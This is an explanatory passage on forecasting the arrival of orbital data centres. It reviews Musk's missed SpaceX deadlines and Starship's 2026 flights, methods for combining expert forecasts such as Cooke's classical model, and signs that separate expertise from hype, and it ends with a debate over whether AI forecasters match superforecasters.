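| First astronauts in orbit | April 2011 | About 2014 | May 2020 |
| An uncrewed capsule goes to Mars | April 2016 | As soon as 2018 | SpaceX dropped the plan in 2017 |
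| Two cargo ships land on Mars | September 2017 | 2022 | Has not happened |
| People fly to Mars | September 2017 | 2024 | Has not happened |
| One Falcon 9 booster flies twice within 24 hours | May 2018 | 2019 | Missed (the fastest by the end of 2025 took about nine days) |
| Starship reaches orbit | September 2019 | Within six months | September 2026 |
| People land on Mars | December 2020 | About 2026 | No crew has left |
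| A Starship flight costs under $10 million | February 2022 | 2024 or 2025 | Missed, as Starship had not yet reached orbit |

None of the nine came true on time. If Musk had given each of them a 90% chance, his Brier score would be 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 he would have got by giving each a 50% chance. He didn't state probabilities, and he called the 2022 date for Mars "aspirational". But he said he was "highly confident" that people would reach Mars by about 2026.

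The list isn't a fair sample, because people remember the grandest promises best, and several of these depend on the same rocket. Musk has done much better on a smaller scale. In 2022 he aimed for 60 launches, and SpaceX made 61. For 2023 he aimed for up to 100, and its Falcon rockets made 96. By then SpaceX had flown Falcon 9 for more than a decade, so he had the regular, quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein look for, which nobody gets on the date of a first Mars landing.

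He has also been right about several things that experienced rocket builders doubted, above all that boosters could land and fly again at a profit. His record therefore supports giving a good deal of weight to his views on what SpaceX can eventually build, but very little to his dates for new vehicles. The three promises in the table that SpaceX did keep took about 2.5, 3 and 14 times as long as he had said. If his estimate of two to three years is multiplied by the smallest of these factors, orbital data centres would become the cheapest option between 2031 and mid-2033. Three cases are too few for a precise correction, and they leave out the promises that SpaceX has never kept.

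### Starship at the end of 2026

Starship has made real progress since Parrack and Moorhouse wrote in May. It reached orbit for the first time on 28 September, according to Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2026). It released 26 Starlink satellites, but one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early, and SpaceX cut the flight from ten hours to just over three. Musk now promises that Starship is "2 to 3 years away from hourly flights", Boyle (2026) reports in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*. That would be 8,760 flights a year, more than 50 times as many as Falcon 9 made in 2025.

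On the next flight, in November, the upper stage spent about 22 hours in space before the launch tower caught it in its mechanical arms. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) describes this as the first such catch. SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but diverted it into the sea. Dinner's *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (2026) notes that the company has not yet recovered a booster of the current version, though it caught three of an earlier version and flew two again.

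SpaceX has therefore shown that it can recover each half of the rocket, but it has never recovered both on the same flight, and before November it had never recovered an upper stage to fly again. Much can still go wrong after recovery. NASA recovered its shuttle orbiters from the first flight, but spent months preparing each one for the next. A caught Starship is good evidence that the engineering works. The cost will depend on how much repair the heat shield and engines need, and outsiders will be able to judge that by how soon the same vehicle flies again.

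At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt data centre would weigh 40,000 tonnes. Launching it would take 400 Starship flights if each carries 100 tonnes, and Starship has made only 15 test flights since April 2023. The reader who questioned the chip failures also doubted Parrack and Moorhouse's fastest scenario, in which Starship launches climb to 10,000 by 2028.

Parrack and Moorhouse's main forecast is surprisingly close to Musk's. If Starship stays on track, they expect orbital data centres to compete on cost within three to five years, between mid-2029 and mid-2031. Musk's window ends in early 2029. The important difference is that Musk's forecast doesn't include the condition about Starship. Parrack and Moorhouse also think orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but could plausibly account for much of what companies build in the 2030s.

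Thermal and spacecraft engineers are the best judges of the radiator and the satellite's mass, and they agree that orbital data centres can work. Satellite manufacturers know what a kilogram of hardware costs, although none has built orbital data centres in large numbers. SpaceX's engineers know most about Starship, but outsiders can't see their cost figures, and SpaceX benefits from optimistic estimates. A forecaster who knows the history of the shuttle, Falcon 9 and Musk's promises can judge better than any of them when data centres will move to orbit.

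For Musk to be right, SpaceX has to routinely reuse both stages of Starship, cut launch costs to around $100 per kilogram, and mass-produce satellites unlike any now in orbit. Suppose each step has a 40% chance of happening by early 2029 if the previous ones do. The chance of all three is then about 6%. If the deadline is 2040 and each step's chance rises to 80%, the chance of all three is about 50%. These percentages are guesses, and a reader who knows more about rockets could improve on them. The chance of routine reuse will be the first to need revising, once SpaceX tries to launch an upper stage for a second time.

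## How should differing forecasts be combined?

Suppose three people estimate the chance that by 2035 data centres in orbit will sell computing more cheaply than those on the ground. A physicist says 5%, a superforecaster says 20%, and the chief executive of a rocket company says 90%. An investor who needs a single probability can get anything from 4% to 38%, depending on how she combines their forecasts.

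### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The obvious method is to add up the probabilities and divide by the number of people, which gives 38%. This is the simplest case of a linear opinion pool, a weighted average of everyone's probabilities:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

With equal weights, each *w* is 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of forecasters. The idea goes back to the scientist Francis Galton, who reported in 1907 that visitors to a country fair had collectively guessed the weight of a dead bull almost exactly, as Cooke (2025) recalls in *Wisdom or Madness*. Galton originally used the median, or middle guess. Here the median is the superforecaster's 20%, which the executive can't change by making a bolder claim.

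Another method is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The forecaster averages these and converts the result back into a probability:

*L* = (1/*n*) × the sum of ln(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)), and *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*L*))

This gives 33% for all three people and 10% without the executive. The plain average without him is 12.5%. So whether the investor includes the executive matters much more than which average she uses.

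The two averages differ most when someone is nearly certain. A forecaster who says 0.1% instead of 1% is making a far stronger claim, perhaps with good reason, but the plain average hardly changes. The log-odds average reflects the difference, but it also gives more influence to forecasters who exaggerate their certainty. If the executive says 99.9% instead of 90%, the log-odds average jumps from 33% to 70%, while the plain average rises only to 42%.

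*Average probabilities, not log odds* raises another objection to averaging log odds. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds gives each event about 32.5%, so the total is about 97% when it should be 100%. Averaging probabilities avoids this by giving each event a third.

### Pushing the average towards 0% or 100%

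An average of forecasts can be too cautious when the forecasters know different things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two people have each seen one toss come up heads, so each gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads. If they saw the same toss, their combined forecast should also be two-thirds. But if they saw different tosses, the coin has come up heads twice, and the combined forecast should be three-quarters.

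Forecasters allow for this by multiplying the average log-odds by a number *d* greater than 1, which is called "extremizing". In the coin example, *d* would have to be 1.58. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents a formula of this type with one adjustable number, developed using data from more than 1,300 experts.

If *d* is 1.5, the physicist and superforecaster's combined forecast of 10% becomes 4%, which is lower than either of their individual forecasts. That could be right if the physicist knows about hardware, the superforecaster knows how often big projects run late, and neither has used the other's knowledge. But if the superforecaster had already read the physicist's work, the investor would be counting the same evidence twice.

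Pushing away from 50% can also be a mistake. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have seen something that makes rain more likely than usual, so the combined forecast should go up, not down. The better formula therefore pushes away from the log-odds of the base rate, *B*:

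new *L* = *B* + *d*(*L* − *B*)

If one in ten claims like the one about orbital data centres came true, the pair's 10% forecast would hardly move. Nobody knows the base rate for space-scale claims, which is a good reason to push the combined forecast only slightly or not at all. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for a model of forecasters with different information, that a small push is more likely to help than to harm.

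### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known form of performance weighting, the classical model, in the late 1980s. Governments and companies have since used it on subjects such as volcanoes, melting ice sheets and nuclear safety. Before the main questions, the experts answer ten or so test questions from their own field. They don't know the answers, but the organisers already do or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the high one.

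These figures divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these shares *pₖ*, and call the shares that the expert actually achieves on *N* test questions *sₖ*. The organisers calculate

*T* = 2*N* × the sum of *sₖ* ln(*sₖ*/*pₖ*)

which is zero for a perfect match. The calibration score, *C*, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance (they look it up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom).

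For example, suppose that on ten questions the true values fall into an expert's four intervals 1, 4, 5 and 0 times. Her calibration score is 0.68. A colleague's counts are 3, 2, 3 and 2, so half the true values lie outside his 90% range, and his score is 0.014.

An expert could be well calibrated but useless if she gave enormous ranges, so there is also an information score, *I*. This is the average over all questions of

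the sum of *pₖ* ln(*pₖ*/*rₖ*)

where *rₖ* is the share of the plausible range that interval *k* covers. Narrower ranges score higher. An expert's weight is then proportional to

*C* × *I* if *C* is at least *α*, and 0 otherwise.

The organisers choose the cutoff, *α*, that gives the combined forecast the highest score on the test questions. Cooke (2016) explains in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that a cutoff is needed for honest answers to earn experts the best score in the long run. He adds that calibration counts for much more than information. Even if the overconfident colleague had twice the information score, he would get only about 4% of the weight, and a cutoff of 0.05 would leave him with none.

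The organisers average the experts' whole distributions, not just their best guesses. The CDC, a US public health agency, asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that the experts' medians averaged 533, while the true number was 200. The median of the combined distribution was close to 200, whether the organisers used equal weights or Cooke's.

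### Do Cooke's weights beat equal weights?

In an early comparison, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two problems with this result. The researchers who made the comparison measured success with the formula from Cooke's model, calibration times information, and they applied it to the same test questions that had set the weights.

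In *Comments*, Clemen (2008) tested the model on questions that had not been used to set the weights. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Cooke's weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) instead split each of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. His weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons.

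Cooke also argues that testing weights by removing one question at a time is unfair. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin comes up heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight. If the tester removes one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as good and gets four times the weight, so the combined forecast gives heads a 68% chance. The tester then scores that forecast on the removed tail. Removing a head favours the second expert in the same way, so the weights always favour the expert who does worse on the removed question.

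*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) is the fullest test of Cooke's weights against equal weights. In each of 33 studies, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the forecasts on the rest, for every possible split. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the 33, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. They typically scored 1.4 times as well as equal weights on the held-back questions, compared with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights. They won because they gave narrower ranges, despite slightly worse calibration. In one study, on surgical procedures, they scored less than half as well as equal weights. By 2020, they had done better in 42 of 49 studies.

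Cooke invented the model and was involved in most of these tests, so he has a stake in the results. The researchers Bolger and Rowe doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to justify unequal weights. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply to them, objects that they did not use the extensive public data on how experts had performed.

The best evidence against the doubters comes from a test that doesn't depend on the weights. If experts on a panel differed only by luck, shuffling their answers among them would make no difference. Cooke and his colleagues shuffled the answers in each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. In 20 panels, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such panels. So differences in skill are usually real, although luck could explain the differences in perhaps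 a fifth of the panels.

The benefit of the weights themselves is less clear. Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' middle figures typically missed the true value by 1.65 times as much as the median from Cooke's weights, and by 1.46 times as much as the median from equally weighted distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining them as distributions. The weights reduced the typical error by only about another 12%.

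Calleo (2026) makes the newest criticism in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, showing that the calibration score is misleading when the test questions share a cause. If every question were about launch prices, for example, one unexpected price cut could put all the answers outside an expert's ranges and give her a very poor score. In three studies, on subjects such as terrorism and oil markets, Calleo estimates that 18–21 questions were equivalent to only 11–13 independent ones. Forecasting questions about AI benchmarks have the same weakness.

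### Weighting people by what they add

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, give weight to people who make the group's forecast better. They score the group from 0 to 100 on each question, with and without each person. Person *j*'s contribution is

*Cⱼ* = the average of (score with *j* − score without *j*)

Anyone with a negative contribution gets no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to theirs.

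If data centres in orbit become cheaper by 2035, including the executive will raise the plain average's score from 23 to 62, a contribution of +39. If they don't, including him will lower it from 98 to 85, a contribution of −13. One question gives very little evidence of how much a forecaster improves the average, so Budescu and Chen used only people who had answered at least ten.

They tested the method on 420 volunteers who forecast current events. It closed 28% of the gap between a plain average and a perfect score, whereas weighting people by their own past scores widened that gap by 39%. They explain that forecasters tend to be right and wrong together, so ordinary scores don't distinguish them well. The contribution measure identifies people who are right when most of the others are wrong.

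Just dropping the people with negative contributions and weighting the rest equally closed 17% of the gap. On 90 later questions, the full method closed 39% of the gap overall, though it did worse than a plain average on economic questions. It also helped a little when professional forecasters predicted European inflation. But weighting can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has, and when they predicted economic growth, neither the method nor a plain average did better than giving every answer the same probability.

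### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have repeatedly found that simple averages of forecasts do better than elaborate weighting. They call this the forecast combination puzzle, a term that *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits to James Stock and Mark Watson.

Simple arithmetic largely explains why equal weights can do better than estimated ones. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, and the second's average squared error is 1.5 times the first's. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give a combined squared error of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% worse. But nobody knows the best weights in advance, and estimates from a short record may easily be wrong by enough to lose that 4%. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports the same explanation from Smith and Wallis, that when the best weights are nearly equal, errors in estimating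 them can reduce accuracy more than the weights improve it.

If the second forecaster's squared error is nine times the first's, the combined forecast's squared error is 0.9 times the first's with the best weights and 2.5 times with equal weights. Weighting is then well worth the trouble. This is probably why Cooke's results look so different from the economists'. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in his later studies failed a standard statistical test of calibration, so there was a lot to gain by identifying the others. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) similarly found that equal weights for combining AI models' answers were competitive when all the models were strong, but did badly once unreliable ones were included.

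Weights also can't remove an error that everybody shares. If the physicist, the superforecaster and the executive all rely on the same mistaken launch price, every weighted average of their forecasts contains the mistake. Cooke studied 40 panels of experts and compared where the truth fell within each expert's stated distributions. The average correlation between experts was 0.39. By the formula used earlier for correlated questions, 11 such experts are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. He also found that agreement among experts did not predict a panel's accuracy. He recommends looking for better experts rather than adding more of them.

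### What does the executive's claim add?

All these averages treat the executive's 90% as an opinion like the others. The investor could instead treat it as evidence, and ask how likely the executive would be to say 90% if the claim were false. The statistician Peter Morris drew this distinction in 1974, in a passage that *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes: "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information".

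Suppose that he would make the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, because he has rockets to sell either way. If the investor starts from the superforecaster's 20%, or odds of 0.25, Bayes' rule gives new odds of

0.25 × 0.95/0.80 = 0.297

which is a probability of 23%. His great confidence has raised her estimate by three percentage points. If the superforecaster had already taken the claim into account, she should not raise it at all.

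His silence should change her estimate much more than his claim would. On the same assumptions, he would stay silent 5% of the time if the claim were true and 20% if it were false, so her estimate should fall from 20% to 6%. The same reasoning applies to sceptics. Suppose a company that builds data centres on land would dismiss the idea 95% of the time if it were wrong and 80% if it were right. Its dismissal should then lower her estimate only from 20% to 17%.

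The 95% and 80% are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the executive would make the claim only 40% of the time when it was false, his statement should raise her estimate to 37%. She could improve that guess by looking up how often the heads of similar companies made such claims about projects that failed. If he also publishes test results or signed contracts, she should judge those separately, because they can be strong evidence even when his opinion is not.

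### Asking a different person about each part

The physicist's 5% covers the whole question, but she is an expert on only part of it. She may be sure that the satellites can work and have settled on 5% mostly because of doubts about prices and dates, where her opinion is no better than other people's.

The investor could therefore split the claim into parts, as with the factory on the Moon, and ask a suitable source about each. Suppose a spacecraft engineer gives a 90% chance that large data centres can work in orbit. Trends in launch and hardware costs suggest a 50% chance that they ever become cheaper than those on the ground, if they work. Forecasters with good records give a 30% chance that this happens by 2035, if it ever happens. The combined probability is

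0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.135

or about 14%. Each number after the first has to assume that the earlier parts have come true.

People often forget this condition, and their result is then far too low. Suppose a plan has five steps that all depend on cheap launch, and launch has a 40% chance of becoming cheap. Each step has a 90% chance of success if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Overall, each step has a 48% chance, and multiplying five of these gives 2.5%. The true chance that all five succeed is 24%, more than nine times as high, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

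Even with the right conditions, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%. But some steps may be unnecessary, or engineers may find a way round one that fails. People also hesitate to give a step 99% even when it is that likely to succeed, and ten small underestimates multiply into a large one. So it helps to check the product against a direct estimate of the whole claim's probability. If the two are far apart, the investor should find out which step is responsible before she trusts either.

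### Domain, record, equality or argument?

| Method | Probability for the invented claim |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all three | 38% |
| Log-odds average of all three | 33% |
| Superforecaster's 20%, updated on the executive's claim | 23% |
| Median | 20% |
| Separate source for each part | 14% |
| Log-odds average without the executive | 10% |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 4% |

Equal weights are easy to defend when the forecasters are similar and their track records are short. They require no estimates that could be wrong, and nobody can accuse the organiser of setting them to favour a friend. But the quality of the combined forecast still depends on who is invited. The executive gets a third of the weight just for being invited, and if he brought two colleagues who repeated his view, the three of them would get 60%.

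Weighting forecasts by each person's track record has the best direct evidence behind it. Some people forecast better than others, and the differences persist and can be large enough to matter. A track record is also harder to fake than a title. However, someone has to collect a few dozen relevant forecasts first, and accurate forecasts about next year's launches are only weak evidence that a person can forecast 2035.

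The case for weighting forecasters by domain is that people who know one subject often don't know another. Budescu and Chen compared forecasters' contributions on inflation and economic growth, two closely related subjects. Only 27% helped the group on both, while 41% helped on just one. If skill doesn't carry over from inflation to growth, it is unlikely to carry over from radiators to the price of computing. For a claim that crosses several fields, it therefore makes sense to choose who answers each part by their domain knowledge, then weight those people equally unless their records are long enough to show who is more accurate.

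It is best to judge only the arguments when the investor can check them. If the physicist shows that a design needs a radiator of a certain size, and the investor can check every step, it doesn't matter who did the calculation or who paid for it, and there is no need to average a correct proof with a wrong opinion. But few investors can check the physics, and even sound arguments can mislead if one side has chosen which ones to present. An investor who can't tell whether the calculation is right, or what it leaves out, has to consider who made it.

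## How can a non-specialist tell an expert from a hype source?

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts with excellent credentials disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes this as the puzzle that started Tetlock's work. Both sides had credentials, so nobody could use credentials to decide which side to believe.

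An investor has to decide whom to trust when an engineer and a rocket company's chief executive disagree about data centres in orbit. A degree in the right subject at least suggests that someone knows the basics. A degree in another field is much weaker evidence, as Pauling's claims about vitamin C showed. Fame and regular media appearances are no better as evidence, since the better-known experts Tetlock studied forecast slightly worse than the others.

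### Why confidence persuades

Listeners seem to find confidence especially hard to ignore. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone had students compare two fictional financial advisers, who each judged how likely 24 stocks were to rise. Both advisers were right about the same number of stocks, but one gave more extreme probabilities. Two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), and most thought that adviser knew more.

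Suppose, using invented numbers, that both advisers were right about 15 of the 24 stocks, but one said 65% every time and the other said 95%. Their Brier scores would be 0.235 and 0.340, where lower is better. The adviser who said 95%, the students' favourite, would have done worse than someone who answered 50% to everything and scored 0.25.

People trust overconfident sources less once they see their mistakes. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed participants the testimony of two witnesses to a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible, according to the British Psychological Society's account of the study.

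In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested when each of these reactions occurs. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, then suggested an answer. Some advisers were about 95% confident and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, participants learned the true weight after each guess. At the end, they rated their adviser's credibility from 1 to 5.

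| Adviser's first five answers | Rating if confident | Rating if cautious |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| All wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

In a second experiment, with 377 people, some participants never learned the true weights. They moved 93% of the way from their own guess to a confident adviser's answer, but only 60% of the way to a cautious one's. The adviser's accuracy made no difference, because these participants had no way to judge it.

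Other participants could give up a ticket in a prize draw to find out how accurate their adviser was. Among those with a cautious adviser, 53% did this at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. So the confident advisers were both more persuasive and less likely to be checked. Among participants who did check, the adviser's confidence had no effect on how far they followed the advice, although people who choose to check may be less swayed by confidence anyway.

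People who hear a forecast about 2035 can't check it until then, so they are in the same position as the people who never learned the true weights. By 2035, the speaker may have sold their shares or made a new forecast.

Modesty isn't a reliable sign of expertise. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective people rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers can also seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next. Well-calibrated forecasters do this, but anyone who wants to impress a thoughtful audience could learn to do it too.

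### How promises attract money and allies

Hype can change what happens as well as what people believe, an effect studied in the sociology of expectations. *Promises, promises, promises* (Making Science Public, 2017) quotes an influential article by Harro van Lente and colleagues, which calls expectations "performative" because they attract "the interest of necessary allies". An investor who believes in a technology pays for it, which makes it more likely to work. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) adds that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when its usefulness is unproven and its makers still need money.

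Musk's forecast of data centres in orbit probably became slightly more likely to come true because investors believed it. According to Brookings, SpaceX sold more than 555 million shares to the public at $135 each in June 2026, or about $75 billion in total. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) reports that the company has tied most of its future value to orbital data centres. If investors had dismissed the idea, SpaceX would probably have raised less money and had less to spend on Starship and the satellites.

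This gives company leaders a reason to exaggerate even if they sincerely expect to succeed. Joly and Le Renard (2021) explain that promoters have to convince many audiences, which can lead them to oversell. Progress then usually takes longer than they said, and disappointment follows. Brown describes such cycles in biotechnology, though he admits the picture may be exaggerated.

Investors' belief in a project can remove only some of its obstacles. Their money can pay for more test flights or a satellite factory, but it can't make a square metre of radiator at a given temperature give off more heat. Self-driving cars had plenty of investors and still arrived years late. When someone raises a large sum for a bold project, a forecaster should ask which of the remaining problems the money can solve, and raise only their estimate of the chance that those will be solved.

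### Exaggeration before the news

Much of the exaggeration in science news starts before journalists write their stories. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper.

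| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories, if the press release exaggerated | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) note in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* that scientists approve their universities' press releases. Domain experts can therefore be hype sources too, when a release exaggerates.

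It isn't clear that exaggeration gets a press release more coverage. In the 2014 study, between 50% and 59% of the exaggerated press releases led to at least one news story, compared with 43% to 52% of the others. Those differences could easily be due to chance. Press releases that warned readers not to treat a correlation as a cause got, if anything, slightly more coverage. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with newer press releases and again found no clear gain in coverage. Exaggeration in press releases was again linked to exaggeration in the news for claims about causes and animal research, but not for advice. However, they mention a Dutch study in which newspapers were 1.5 times as likely to pick up an exaggerated press release.

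Press officers may have learned from the first study. Bratton, Adams and colleagues found that causal overstatements in press releases became less common after it appeared (*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, 2020).

These studies covered health research, so the percentages may differ for rockets or AI. The remedy is still to read at least the summary of the original paper. A reader who did that for Turyshev's work on orbital data centres would have found a caveat about cost instead of the "physics wall" in the headline.

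### Signs that deserve more weight

A dated, checkable claim lets listeners find out later whether the speaker was right. In July 2026 Musk said of SpaceX's orbital data centres, "We start flying them next year". People will know by the end of 2027 whether he was right, provided they agree on what counts as a data centre. A date doesn't make a claim likely to be true, as Musk's earlier dates for Mars show.

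Track records are most useful when they include the misses, because almost anyone can list a few successes. If speakers don't publish their misses, other people sometimes do. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had logged 12 prominent predictions. Five had fallen due, and only the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The site chooses "the loudest public predictions", so its 20% success rate doesn't show how accurate AI forecasts are in general, and five results are too few to rank the forecasters.

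Published calculations let other people find mistakes. David Denkenberger could correct Parrack and Moorhouse's radiator calculation only because they had published their working. But a long spreadsheet can be meant only to impress. A reader can test one by changing the most uncertain number, such as the launch price, and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

It is also a good sign when people say what would change their minds, and then change them. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. One of his reasons was that language models didn't seem good at producing new insights. In August 2026, after AI had solved important open problems in mathematics, he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that this was "clearly no longer the case" and that AI forecasters were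 now close to the best human ones. He also says that he has been working with a company that makes AI forecasters. That is a reason to look for other evidence, but his earlier view is still public and anyone can see why he changed it.

Experts who have engaged with the other side can usually describe its view in a way that side would accept. One test is how a writer reports Sam Altman's view of data centres in space. He called them "ridiculous", but Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'* also quotes him limiting this to "the current landscape" and adding, "It will make sense someday." A writer who quotes only "ridiculous" misrepresents his view. The evidence for this sign is indirect. Tetlock found that people who habitually weighed one consideration against another were less overconfident, but he didn't test how fairly they described their opponents.

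Staking money is informative if the speaker loses it when the claim is false. Someone who risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b* can expect to profit only if the probability of winning is above

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

A person who offers to risk $800 to win $200 on a claim should believe it is at least 80% likely. Shares in one's own company are a weaker stake. Musk owns a great deal of SpaceX, but its shares can rise on a promise long before the promise is due, so owning them doesn't commit him to a date. A reputation is an even weaker stake if nobody keeps count of wrong predictions.

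The last sign is support from specialists who have nothing to gain. It is even better if they would rather the claim were false.

### Who gains from doubt?

Altman's best-known attack on Musk's plan came on 11 July 2026, during a public quarrel in which Musk had been calling him a scammer. Altman replied that Musk was the one selling "public market investors on short-term space datacenters", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*. SpaceX had first sold shares to the public the month before, and OpenAI had confidentially filed to do the same, so the two companies would be competing for some of the same investors.

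Altman therefore gains if people doubt Musk, and Musk gains if they believe him. Altman had also considered buying a rocket company, Stoke Space, to put data centres in orbit, according to Fortune (2026), so he probably doesn't think the idea is worthless. His more careful statements are consistent with this. He told an audience that orbital data centres were "not something that's going to matter at scale this decade", Samaa TV reports, which could still be true if SpaceX flew a few of them in 2027. The two men disagree about how soon the idea will matter commercially, though this is hard to tell from their insults.

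Fortune (2026) reports that Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, has also dismissed Musk's plan. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's biggest backers, so his agreement with Altman adds little evidence against the plan.

Other companies that want to build data centres in orbit are much better sources. Сизов (2026), *Альтман і Маск полаялися в соцмережах через космічні ЦОДи*, a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says their founders agree with Altman about the timing. The Google team working on a similar project and engineers who did the calculations for fun also agree. They all expect little to change until rockets are much cheaper and factories can mass-produce the satellites. The founders would find it easier to raise money if Musk were right, so their doubts deserve more weight than Altman's.

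It helps to compare what a company's leader says online with what the company tells investors when it sells shares. Misleading investors in a share sale can lead to lawsuits, which gives the company a reason to mention bad news. SpaceX was more cautious when it sold its shares. According to Сизов, it admitted that Starship might not be fully reusable soon and that it might have to throw away the upper stage on every flight. Companies also list many risks that never happen, so the warning is only moderate evidence.

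Critics with nothing to sell can still gain from expressing doubt, because sceptical readers like to hear that a famous person is wrong. The blog post *Portents Of Doom* (2026) calls Musk "the world champion of totally implausible projections". Its evidence is that SpaceX put its potential market at $28.5 trillion, while the US economy produces nearly $32 trillion a year. Readers can check both figures, but the comparison is too harsh, because a company's potential market normally covers the whole world, whose economy is nearly four times as large, and includes sales that rivals might make. Even so, $28.5 trillion is about a quarter of what the world produces in a year, so the critic is probably right to find the figure implausible.

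### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

People who sell forecasts have interests too. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. For the best system, from the company Cassi AI, the *p*-value was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference.

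Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work to governments and companies, and would lose customers if a cheap AI did the job as well. Its *Not So Fast* makes several objections. The superforecasters' answers date from July 2024, when they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions that AI systems answer. Some of the questions are about sports results and temperature records, where quick access to data is a big advantage. The forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it saw, so AI systems may also be copying those prices.

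These are good objections, and the institute had already listed the old comparison among its own caveats. Dominus (2026) strengthens the point about market prices. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 entrants tested on ForecastBench had done worse than the market price they saw. None of the entrants, including the superforecasters, had convincingly beaten it.

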